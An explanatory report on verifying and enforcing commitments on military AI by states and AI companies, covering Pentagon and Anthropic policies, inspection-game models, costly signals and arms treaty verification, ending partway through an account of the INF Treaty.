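# Can Commitments on Military AI Be Trusted? Verification and Penalties for States and Companies

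## What counts as a commitment on military AI, and what makes one believable

Military artificial intelligence is software that helps armed forces find targets, steer vehicles, sift intelligence, plan operations and, in some weapons, choose what to attack. Governments have published rules on parts of it for more than a decade. Companies that build AI models now publish their own rules on what customers, including armies, may do with them. Most of these rules are one party's statements about its own future conduct, and that party can usually revise them. Whether an outsider should believe such a statement depends partly on who can check it and who may change it.

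One of the better-known promises by a state is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, an internal order of the US Department of Defense (which the administration has also called the Department of War since September 2025). The order covers autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. It requires designers to build them so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not ban them. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it, unless it falls into an exempt class, such as supervised systems that shoot down incoming attacks on a base or ship. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approvals in cases of urgent military need.

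Mostly, only the Pentagon could tell whether it had broken this promise, because the approving officials and the members of the working group that advises them all work there. An outsider would struggle to judge even with access to the files, because the 2023 text, as the Arms Control Association noted, again leaves "appropriate levels" of human judgment undefined. Two competent engineers could disagree about whether a particular drone passes. The order also doesn't cover the CIA, which has had an active part in armed drone operations abroad, according to *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic. The order names no penalty, so a programme manager who skipped the review would face whatever discipline superiors chose, and a foreign government would have no claim under it.

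Congress provides a partial outside check through its watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In October 2026 the GAO published a survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the tenets come from a 2021 memo, not from Directive 3000.09. Even these limited findings required auditors with the right to question officials.

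The weapons ban in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the published rules for customers of its Claude models, is an example of a company commitment. Customers may not use the products to develop or test weapons, to write or run software for targeting and fire control, or to arm drones. Anthropic's own Safeguards Team monitors customers' use. If the team suspects a violation, Anthropic may warn the customer or cut off some or all of their access.

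Anthropic's policy sounds firmer than the Pentagon's order because it names a penalty, but that penalty falls on the customer. By publishing the ban, Anthropic also tells the public that it will not knowingly supply weapons work. If the company ignored a violation, though, the policy would give outsiders no remedy. The policy also lets Anthropic tailor the restrictions in contracts with certain government customers if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate, so someone who reads only the ban cannot know which government customers it covers in full.

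### The vocabulary

A commitment is a public or contractual statement that a state or company will or will not do something. Restraint is any self-imposed limit on developing, buying, selling or using a military capability. Either can exist without the other, though people tend to treat them as the same thing. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, surveys historical attempts to limit weapons. In one of its examples, the United States and the Soviet Union showed restraint without a commitment when they chose not to pursue anti-satellite weapons and neutron bombs, with no formal agreement. Conversely, a government that promises to forgo a weapon it never wanted makes a commitment without limiting itself.

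A halt permanently stops an activity already under way, while a pause stops it temporarily. Outsiders can rarely tell the two apart on the day of the announcement. A party that calls its halt a pause can resume without breaking its word, so the conditions for resuming matter as much as the stop itself.

Monitoring means gathering information about what a party is doing. Verification means using that information to judge whether the party is keeping a commitment, and compliance means actually keeping it. Extensive monitoring may allow very little verification. For example, a satellite might count the drones on an airfield every day for a year without revealing whether a person or a program picks their targets.

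Credibility is how strongly an informed outsider should expect a party to keep its commitment. Because this is a forecast, a party may keep a promise that nobody had good reason to believe, or fail to keep one that looked solid.

All of this assumes agreement on what the promise covers, and for autonomous weapons there is no such agreement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of a shared meaning as a critical gap in US policy. Governments also disagree with each other. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that, in the 2025 talks among state experts in Geneva, India, Japan and Singapore favoured a description limited to weapons that identify, select and engage targets. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, replied that selecting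 a target already includes identifying it, and that adding "identify" might narrow the talks too far. If a weapon fits only one of the two descriptions, a state could use it and keep its promise on one reading while breaking it on the other.

### Four kinds of promise

CNAS classifies arms control by the stage of a weapon's life it covers: access to the technology, development and production, the quantity a state may hold, and use in war. Limits on quantity are poorly suited to software because copies cost almost nothing to make. For military AI, it is more useful to distinguish promises not to develop a capability, not to deploy it, not to use it in a given way, and not to sell it.

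A promise not to develop a military AI system rules out the research and engineering needed to build it. It is attractive because it prevents the capability from existing, instead of leaving it built but unused. But it is very hard to check, because the work happens in offices, on computers that are also used for civilian work.

A party that promises not to deploy a system may build and test it but may not issue it to its forces. The Pentagon's directive draws the line at fielding, which it defines as placing a weapon in operational use as opposed to tests, exercises or experiments. The weakness of this promise is that little may separate a finished system from a fielded one. Fielding a missile involves trucks, crews and bases, while fielding an AI function in a drone already in service may take only a software update.

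A promise not to use a capability in a given way leaves the weapon in service but restricts how it is used, for example by requiring a person to approve each strike. Evidence of a breach arises only in operations, and the wreckage rarely shows who or what chose the target. CNAS found that flat prohibitions on a weapon generally held up better than rules permitting it in some circumstances, and that limits on submarine warfare and aerial bombing gave way once states were at war.

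Promises not to sell restrict what others can get, and they matter most for companies and for states that export arms. Sales are easier to check because they leave invoices and licences, and the buyer knows what arrived. It is harder to check what happens to the weapons afterwards. The Pentagon's directive permits foreign sales of autonomous weapons through the ordinary review procedures, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected to it partly on the ground that the United States would lose exclusive control over weapons that left the country.

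Actual commitments tend to mix these. Anthropic's ban is a condition of sale that restricts what customers develop and how they use the product. The Pentagon's order sets conditions on development and fielding but forbids neither.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

The classic arms control agreements between Washington and Moscow dealt with large objects, such as missile silos, which stay in place and show up in satellite photographs. Under several of these agreements, each side monitored the other using what arms controllers call national technical means, meaning its own satellites and other intelligence.

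Satellites can reveal much less about military AI. CNAS points out that a "smart" bomb and a "dumb" one of the same type may look identical, since the difference is in the code. On-site inspection, in which the other party or an international body visits the place where the limited activity would occur, can reveal more. But inspectors who read the code learn only what the system could do that day. After they leave, the owner can install different software on every unit at once, far more easily than it could build missiles. Inspection also exposes the system's weak points to a rival, so a military may refuse it even if it has no plans to cheat. This conflict is called the transparency-security trade-off.

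Much of the technology is also dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. An agreement therefore needs the cooperation of more parties, and what it covers is harder to define. CNAS notes that "no AI" is less clear than "no gas", and that a pledge to keep all AI out of warfare would resemble a nineteenth-century pledge to fight without industrial technology.

Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises five regional consultations that the UN's disarmament research institute facilitated in 2025. Participants across regions described industry as decisive in shaping military AI through design choices, data, testing and maintenance after deployment. If they are right, a government can make a promise in good faith but depend on its suppliers to keep it. An inspector with access to every air base in the country could still miss the relevant work because it took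 place at a software company.

Checking may still be possible in some cases if states limit what is visible instead of what worries them. CNAS gives the example of small armed drones. States worried about autonomous swarms could ban all small armed drones, because cameras can detect a drone but not the software it runs. The ban would also cover remotely piloted drones, which some armies want to keep.

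### Four questions to put to any promise

Whether anyone can see a breach depends on the physical and digital traces it leaves. A forbidden missile test leaves many, while a changed threshold in a targeting program may leave only one line in a log.

Evidence of whether a commitment is being kept does little good if only the party that made the commitment can see it. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine and opened the way for systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it. The document was unclassified, and anyone with a copy could have spotted the change, but the public learned of it in June from Bloomberg, whose account appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

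Whether a commitment is believable depends partly on who would penalize a breach, and how. CNAS argues that the threat of retaliation in kind deters states at war much more than legal consequences or international disapproval. A company has no enemy that would retaliate in kind, so any penalty would have to come from customers, employees, investors, courts or governments, each of which would have to notice the breach and care about it.

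A state that keeps a commitment to limit military AI mainly gives up military advantage, which CNAS regards as the most important influence on whether states want a limit at all. A company mainly gives up revenue. In January 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed his department to require vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, so a company that keeps a narrower policy may lose contracts. A promise that requires sacrifice tells outsiders more about the party making it than one that doesn't, but it is harder to believe because the temptation to break it persists.

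Formal models develop a simple comparison between the gain from cheating and the expected loss. Suppose a party would gain *g* by cheating, has a probability *p* of being caught, and would then lose *c*. If it cares only about the expected result, it keeps its word when *p* × *c* is greater than *g*. The probability *p* depends on what outsiders can see and who is allowed to look. A penalty of 100 with a one-in-ten chance of discovery will not deter such a party if it stands to gain 20, because its expected loss is only 10.

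### Who promises, in what form

States, AI companies and arms makers all make commitments, though arms makers do so mostly in contracts with the governments that buy from them. The form of a commitment determines who can change it and how quickly.

| Form | Who makes it | Who can change or end it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two or more states | The parties together; one state can usually leave alone | Often years to amend; typically months of notice to leave |
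| Declaration | One state or a group | Each state, for itself | At once |
| Directive | A government department | The department's leaders, or the head of government above them | Weeks to months |
| Contract | A state and an AI company or arms maker | Both parties by agreement; a government buyer can often end it alone | As fast as the parties agree, or at expiry |
| Usage policy | An AI company | The company alone | Within a day, if it wishes |

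A commitment made by directive can change slowly or quickly. The Department of Defense issued its directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), then amended it in 2017 and replaced it in 2023. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave officials 90 days to update it again, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid revision and asked how the department would mitigate them. A senator's letter can embarrass the department but cannot stop the revision. Congress as a whole has more power, and NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would write some of the directive's testing rules into statute and make the Pentagon report incidents with autonomous weapons to Congress. If the bill passed,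 the department could no longer drop those rules on its own authority.

Some commitments are weaker than a directive. Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told KJZZ that the responsible-AI tenets were ultimately a memo, not a department instruction. Company policies are the easiest to change. ConductAtlas, an unofficial tracker of companies' terms, recorded wording for Anthropic's weapons ban in May 2026 that differs from the text published later.

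The evidence on states does not really support the idea that slower forms of commitment are stronger. CNAS judged that an agreement's legal status had little or no bearing on its success. States broke binding treaties in both world wars, but they have complied with informal arrangements such as the Australia Group, which restricts exports useful for chemical and biological weapons. The CNAS finding comes from states that could monitor one another and retaliate. Companies can do neither, so how easily they can rewrite a promise may matter a good deal more.

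## What game theory says about promises, inspections and penalties

Comparing *p* × *c* with *g* treats the chance of discovery as fixed. In practice an inspector influences it by deciding how often and how closely to look, and a party that means to cheat plans around those decisions. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, models this situation with inspection games. Dresher and Kuhn introduced these games in the early 1960s with the monitoring of American and Soviet arms agreements in mind, according to *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015). *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines such a game as a model of an inspector who verifies that another party, the inspectee, keeps a legal obligation it may have an interest in violating. The same mathematics applies to financial auditing and pollution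 control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002).

### The inspection game

Suppose a government has promised not to put a certain targeting program into service. If it breaks the promise undetected, it gains 4 units of, say, money or military advantage. If an inspector catches it, it has to withdraw the program and ends up 6 units worse off than if it had never cheated. Keeping the promise is worth 0 for now. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 4 × (1 − *p*) − 6 × *p* = 4 − 10*p* on average. That is negative whenever *p* is above 0.4, so the government does better by keeping its promise if the inspector would catch a breach half the time, but not if she would catch it a third of the time.

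If the loss is only 1, the expected gain from cheating is 4 − 5*p*, so honesty is the better choice only when the chance of detection, *p*, exceeds 0.8. Inspectors must therefore be much more likely to detect cheating when the penalty is weak.

These thresholds assume that a cheat loses its gain when it is caught. If it keeps the gain, the test is simply whether *p* × *c* exceeds *g*, and with a gain of 4 and a loss of 6 the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.67. The higher threshold may be more realistic for software, because inspectors can watch a state cut up a missile but cannot easily confirm that it has deleted every copy of a program.

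Keeping a promise usually also means giving something up, such as a contract or a military advantage. If that sacrifice is worth 1, honesty has a payoff of −1 instead of 0, and cheating is deterred only when its expected payoff is below −1. The threshold becomes the gain plus the sacrifice, divided by the gain plus the loss.

| Loss on discovery | Keeping costs 0 | Keeping costs 1 | Keeping costs 3 | Keeping costs 6 |
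|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | none | none |

A value of 1.0 in the table means that even certain detection only makes honesty and cheating equally attractive. "None" means that, in this model, no amount of monitoring would make honesty the better choice, because a party would lose more by keeping the promise than by being penalized for breaking it.

Suppose the inspector pays 1 for each inspection, always finds a breach in progress when she inspects, and loses 10 for each breach she misses. If she always inspected, the government would always comply and she would be wasting her money, but if she never inspected, it would always cheat. Such games typically have a mixed equilibrium, in which each side acts unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with no better option. Here she inspects 40% of the time and the government cheats 10% of the time. Raising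 the government's loss from being caught from 6 to 16 lets her inspect only 20% of the time, but the government still cheats 10% of the time, because that rate depends on her costs and losses, not on its penalty.

She can do better by announcing an inspection rate and sticking to it. If the government knows that she will inspect 45% of the time, it loses 0.5 on average by cheating, so it stops. Von Stengel, a mathematician at the London School of Economics, describes in a talk abstract how an inspector can induce legal behaviour by committing to a strategy like this, as long as she has inspections left. But her announcement is itself a promise, and she is tempted to break it because she pays for inspections that find nothing.

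The proviso that the inspector has inspections left matters for agreements that allow a fixed number of visits. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) models an inspector who spreads a limited number of inspections over a longer run of periods, and an inspectee who can count them. Once the inspector has used the last one, nothing deters a violation. The inspectee may also violate more than once and gain more from some violations than others. For example, a state that diverts nuclear material bit by bit gains most when it has enough for a bomb. An inspector who uses up her visits early has none left for the periods when the inspectee would gain most from a violation.

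### What to do about an alarm

Inspectors may raise an alarm about an honest party or miss a cheat. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) includes both errors in its model because inspectors have limited staff, equipment and time. Suppose that 10% of parties cheat, and that inspection catches 80% of cheats but also raises a false alarm about 10% of honest parties. Out of 1,000 parties, inspectors would flag 80 of the 100 cheats and 90 of the 900 honest parties. Of those 170 alarms, 80 (about 47%) would be correct. Of the 830 parties that pass, 20 (about 2.4%) would be cheating.

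An inspector who punished every alarm at once would punish an honest party slightly more often than a cheat. But alarms shouldn't be ignored, since one alarm raises the probability of cheating from 10% to nearly half. It makes more sense to inspect again. If a second, independent inspection also raises an alarm, the probability climbs to about 88%, and if it is clean, the probability drops to about 16%. The second inspection needs to be independent because two inspectors who read the same ambiguous log will probably make the same mistake, and the second alarm then adds little evidence.

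What a government concludes from an inspection depends on how likely it already thought cheating was, as well as on the result. If it starts with a 50% estimate that its rival is cheating, an alarm from the same inspection raises that estimate to about 89%, while a clean result still leaves it at 18%. Two governments with different starting estimates can therefore reason correctly from the same inspection report and disagree about whether to stay in the agreement.

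False alarms also weaken the reason to be honest. If every alarm brings a loss of 6, an honest party with a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm loses 0.6 on average, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 0.4 to 0.46. If the loss is only 1, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.82, and an inspection that catches 80% of cheats no longer deters. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, note the same effect in a richer model, where a deal is harder to sustain when false alarms are more likely, because a state that complies may be punished anyway.

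The opposite failure is to detect a breach and do nothing. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. This is a partisan reading of the record, but the arithmetic supports the concern. If a government acts on only half of the breaches it finds, 80% detection deters no better than 40% detection with action on every breach, and 40% is the break-even point in the first example. Some reluctance is practical, because a government that reveals how it learned of a breach may lose the source it would need to catch the next one.

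### Why honest parties refuse inspectors

Agreements to limit weapons are rare, though they should be common if inspections can reveal cheating and both sides would save money by not arming. Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain this, because a state can always prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period the watching state either makes an offer on the issues in dispute or takes costly action, such as an attack or a build-up of its own. The state that might arm decides whether to admit monitors, whether to accept the offer, and then whether to invest secretly in weapons. A deal that relies on the watching state's own intelligence, which Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, holds only if

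δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

τ is the chance that the watching state detects an investment in a given period, and λ is the chance that the investment produces a usable weapon. S is the two sides' combined gain from the deal. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than under punishment, k is the cost of investing, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. The left-hand side is the most the cheat could lose, multiplied by the chance that the cheating is discovered. It contains λ because Coe and Vaynman assume that a newly armed state reveals its weapon to bargain harder. For any given temptation, the inequality gives a minimum τ, which they call the transparency requirement.

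A state whose rival cannot see enough from outside may admit inspectors, which raises τ and creates an "open" deal. If inspectors learned only whether their host was complying, some deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. But they also see how a base is guarded and what else is parked there, which improves the watching state's prospects in a war. Past a certain level of access, the watching state would do better to exploit what it has learned than to honour the deal, so the host will not allow more. This sets a ceiling on τ. If reassurance requires a 70% chance of detection and the ceiling is 50%, no deal exists. If reassurance requires 50% and the ceiling is 70%, any level between them will do.

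This is exactly the transparency-security trade-off. The host must promise not to cheat, but the inspecting state must also promise not to use what it sees, and nobody can inspect its intentions.

Iraq in the 1990s is one of their examples. Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at sensitive sites such as his palaces and the premises of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding weapons work and guarding Saddam, so a visit thorough enough to settle the weapons question would also have shown how to reach him. The fear was reasonable, since the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the refusals as evidence of hidden weapons. In the terms of the alarm example, they treated refusal as a reliable signal of cheating,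 although an honest but frightened government would have refused too.

Britain had a milder version of the same worry in the early 1930s. It opposed inspections of air and ground forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen.

Debs and Monteiro explain the Iraqi failure differently, arguing that no inspection could have proved that Iraq had no programme. Coe and Vaynman reply that enough inspectors could have done so, and that the Iraq Survey Group did when it searched the country after the 2003 invasion. However, that group worked under an occupation, with access that few governments would grant to a rival. Sufficient access is therefore possible, but it may have to be that extreme. Their wider claim rests on three settings, Iraq, the years between the world wars and the Cold War, whose arms races account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries.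 The trade-off did not necessarily cause all of that spending, since other obstacles may also have hindered the same talks.

The trade-off is sharper for weapons that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian goods, because inspectors must search more places more thoroughly. It is also sharper at military sites, where unrelated secrets are close by, than at plants run by civilian firms. Inspecting the software that links an army's sensors to its guns could reveal how the whole army fights, whereas inspecting a missile silo reveals something about one missile force.

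Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could inspect a state and report only whether it had complied. Both sides would have to trust that party's honesty and its defences against spies, and the inspections in Iraq failed to keep spies out. They also expect better sensors to help, since a state that can see more from outside has less need to enter. Satellite photography reduced the need to inspect missile silos on site, but it is hard to see what sensor would do the same for code.

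Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, examine how a technology's characteristics make the trade-off worse or better. They point out that nearly all military technology has civilian uses, so calling something dual-use explains little. They ask how easily an observer can tell the military version from the civilian one, and how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need more access when the two versions are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe sorted twenty-four technologies by these criteria and compared the result with the record of agreements.

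| | Military use easy to tell apart | Military use hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for agreement | Nuclear materials: agreements with intrusive inspection of a narrow activity |
| Many uses | Warships, aircraft: agreements that rely on intelligence or restricted visits | Drones, cyber weapons, modern anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

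Nuclear power shows why spread matters. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But nuclear plants are largely separate from the rest of a country's forces, so inspectors learn little about its tanks. Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner of the table the dead zone. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because other space systems had the same abilities built in, and that inspections might disclose too much.

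The researchers predict that AI will fall in the dead zone. Any sign that a system is military would be in its code, and the same methods are used in so many weapons and products that a state would fear showing them to anyone. This is a forecast, not a result from the data. The sorting also depends on judgement, because a technology may score high on one criterion and low on another, and the researchers decided which mattered more. Still, the forecast fits the features of AI that matter in their theory, and anyone disputing it would have to name a part of military AI that outsiders can distinguish from civilian AI or separate from other systems. CNAS's idea of banning all small armed drones is one attempt to do so.

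Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms own the sites, but Vaynman and Volpe warn that inspecting a widely used civilian technology can expose trade secrets and reveal how fast a country could convert its factories to war production. Much AI work takes place in company data centres, so inspections there might expose fewer military secrets but still reveal commercial ones.

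Vaynman and Volpe propose that states limit behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. Others can observe the effects of what armed forces do, such as what they attack, without reading anybody's code. They acknowledge that the injured side can respond only after the damage is done.

### Signals that cost something

Besides accepting inspection, a party can make its promise believable by changing its own incentives or by doing something that a cheat would be unwilling to do. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s. He was concerned with threats, and asked why Moscow would believe that the United States would fight a nuclear war over an ally. According to *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter, 2025), his answer was that a state gains credibility by giving up its freedom to back out. Schelling advised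 leaving "as little room as possible for judgment or discretion" in carrying out a threat.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon distinguishes two ways leaders can make a commitment credible. They can tie their hands, so that they suffer a loss only if they fail to follow through, or they can sink costs, spending resources up front whatever happens later, for example by mobilising troops. His main example of tying hands is the audience cost, the loss a leader suffers with the public at home for backing down from a public statement. Fearon introduced the term in a 1994 article, where, according to Reiter, he argued that democracies face higher audience costs and can therefore make more credible threats.

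A small example shows how such signals work for a promise of restraint. Suppose an agreement on military AI is worth 8 to a government that means to honour it. A government that means to cheat expects to get only 3 before it is discovered and the agreement collapses. If joining requires each government to spend 5 on testing and inspection facilities, the honest one comes out 3 ahead and the cheat 2 behind, so only the honest one joins. A public pledge that would lose a government 5 in support if broken would also keep the cheat out, and the honest government would keep the full 8, which is much of the appeal of tying hands. Fearon held that leaders should generally prefer tying hands to sinking costs when they can, even though it locks them in and makes war more likely.

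However, both signals depend on the risk of discovery. A government that planned to cheat and expected never to be caught would value the agreement at 8 or more, so it would give up the 5 or make the pledge as readily as an honest government. A signal can replace detection only if sending it removes the means of cheating. Demolishing a missile factory makes cheating slower and more expensive, but deleting an AI model does so only if no copy survives.

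Fearon's theory is also harder to apply to promises of restraint than to threats. Voters can usually see when a president threatens to send troops and then does not, but they would have to find out about a broken promise on targeting software before they could punish it. The audience cost, like any other penalty, therefore shrinks as detection becomes less likely. Surveys can test whether voters would want to punish such a breach at all.

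Reiter argues that leaders seldom tie their hands. Studying mainly the period since 1945, he finds that every alliance treaty is worded flexibly enough for a member to stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. The purest case of tied hands is the doomsday machine in Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove*, but Reiter finds no state that gave computers the power to start a war. He argues that even the Soviet Perimeter system did not do so. Leaders fear being dragged into the wrong war, so they prefer to sink costs, which makes their commitments more credible while leaving them free to stay out.

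Reiter limits this claim to commitments to fight, and allows that leaders may strike the balance differently for other commitments. But a promise to restrain military AI raises a comparable fear, that of staying bound while a rival pulls ahead. If Reiter is right about the motive, such promises are likely to include escape clauses, like the urgent-need waiver in the Pentagon's directive and the tailored terms that Anthropic allows some government customers.

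Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply the theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They cover governments and firms, and draw four mechanisms from earlier scholarship, two of them Fearon's.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking the commitment | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
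| Sunk costs | At the start, with no refund | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | In the future, over time | Sustained verification, or accounting for AI chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but the sender can offset them later | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

These mechanisms differ in how much they reveal about military restraint. A testing facility is useful to a government whether or not it plans to field autonomous weapons, so paying for one proves little about its intentions. A company may recover what it spends on interpretable models through better products, and the more it recovers, the less the spending distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones. Installment costs look more promising, because outsiders who cannot see a hidden breach may still notice when a party stops paying for verification or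 stops reporting its chips. An early lapse would serve as a warning, though possibly a false one.

CSET also warns that commercial actors may understand the costs of a signal differently from governments, and that officials who lack context may misread what a company is signalling. A defence ministry might take a firm's pledge as a considered policy when the firm sees it as marketing, or the reverse.

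### A state and a company in the same game

The quantities in the inspection game apply to states and companies alike, but they stand for different things.

| Quantity | State | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from an unseen breach | Military advantage over a rival | Contract revenue and favour with a government customer |
| Who might detect it | Rival intelligence services, the state's own auditors and legislators | The customer, employees, journalists |
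| Loss on discovery | The rival drops its own restraint; reputation suffers | Customers and staff leave; courts or regulators may act |
| Cost of keeping the promise | Advantage forgone, which grows if the rival arms | Sales forgone, which grow if buyers insist on wider terms |
| What an inspection exposes | Weak points in this and other weapons | Trade secrets and customers' data, some of it classified |

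The biggest difference between companies and states is who inspects them. In the standard game, the inspector suffers from a breach and wants to find it, just as a rival state has reason to expose a broken treaty. If a company quietly lets an army use its model for work that its policy forbids, the army is best placed to know, but it wanted the work done and has a reason to keep quiet. Detection then falls to employees or reporters, who have less access and may face legal limits on what they can disclose.

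A government can also change a company's payoffs. In the first example, the gain was 4, the loss 6 and the detection threshold 0.4. If the government withholds a contract worth 5 from any company that keeps its restrictions, the threshold rises to 0.9. If the contract is worth 7, even certain detection would not deter the company from breaking its pledge. Hegseth's instruction that vendors accept any lawful use raises the gain from dropping restrictions in this way. A government could also raise the loss by making it unlawful to break a pledge. States have no comparable authority above them, but a rival that arms can increase what a state loses by restraint just as sharply.

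The models assume that each party is a single actor with one set of interests. This is not true of states, because ministries, armed services and intelligence agencies want different things, and a new government may not value its predecessor's promise. But Vaynman argues, according to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), that uncertainty from leadership changes or unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. Companies are also divided, between staff who wrote a restriction and staff who sell to the customers it excludes. This division may improve detection, since an employee who objects to a breach can leak it.

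The models also assume that everyone knows the payoffs. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the monitoring state is uncertain only about whether the other side has invested in weapons. In a contest over military AI, neither side knows how much a given system would change a war, and each may overrate the other's systems. These errors affect how tempted each side is to cheat, and therefore how much access each side demands. A company can judge the value of a contract far better than a general can judge the value of an algorithm. But it knows much less about what it would lose by breaking a commitment, which depends on whether customers would care and whether any court would hear the case.

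A third assumption is that successful cheating soon becomes public because the cheat wants to use its new strength in bargaining. But a state with a better targeting program may prefer to hide it, since a rival that learns of it can adapt. A company in secret breach has even less to gain from disclosure, because it earns the same revenue either way. Without this assumption, the left-hand side of the inequality shrinks to δτ(1 − λ)S, so deterrence relies entirely on someone spotting the breach while it is going on, which happens with probability τ.

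## Arms treaties with inspections

If a party benefits from a breach as long as nobody notices it, deterrence depends on outsiders detecting it. States have tried to make detection more likely by writing inspections into treaties, and some of those treaties lasted long enough to show what happened when one side caught the other cheating. In April 2026, about 60 arms control professionals, early-career researchers and graduate students spent two days analysing a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden. They published their results as short online posts, not journal articles, so the figures are rough comparisons.

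### How strict the treaties were on paper

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 for what they call verification intensity. The score combines six variables, with more weight on the four they thought bore directly on checking weapons.

| Variable | What it records | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism count | How many separate ways of checking compliance the agreement creates | 2.0 |
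| Access depth | How far inspectors may go into a site or weapon | 2.0 |
| Trigger automaticity | Whether inspections happen automatically, or the host can delay or refuse them | 1.5 |
| Phase coverage | How many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover | 1.5 |
| Inspector independence | Whether the parties inspect each other or a third party does it | Lower |
| National technical means | What the agreement provides about each side's own satellites and sensors | Lower |

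START I, the 1991 treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, scored highest at 58.69. Its successor New START scored 56.84, the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty 53.74, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran 48.82.

On average, agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points higher for strictness of verification than agreements on low-risk ones. But treaties on weapons of mass destruction differ from one another by much more. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, scored 18.82, almost 40 points below START I. The Open Skies Treaty, which let states fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other, scored 36.47, above the high-risk average, though it limited no weapons.

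The weights are a judgement, and users can change them in the team's online tool. Giving independence more weight than the number of mechanisms would raise the scores of treaties with international inspectors. Giving national technical means more weight would favour Washington and Moscow instead. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, found that all ten clauses in the database that forbid interference with a rival's satellites and sensors are in bilateral treaties.

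Wan and colleagues attribute the top scores to political symmetry: the United States and the Soviet Union had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other. This fits three of their top four but not the Iran deal, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspected only Iran. Iran accepted this in exchange for sanctions relief. So a state may also accept one-sided inspection if it gets enough in return, which matters for AI because the parties may be very unequal.

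These scores measure a treaty's design, not whether states comply with it. The INF Treaty's text would earn the same score for 1990, when inspectors were watching crews destroy missiles, as for 2015, 14 years after inspections ended. The Iran deal also shows this limit, because its inspections worked but could not keep the United States in the deal. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024), IAEA reports confirmed that Iran was still complying at first after the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran reduced its compliance later, as the sanctions tightened.

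### The INF Treaty, step by step

The INF Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Each government first gave the other the number and location of its missiles and launchers, with diagrams of the sites, and updated the figures every six months. Inspectors then visited the sites to compare the lists with what was there. Without the lists, they would have had to search a whole country for hidden missiles and could never have been sure they had found them all. The lists also meant that finding a single unlisted banned missile proved a breach.

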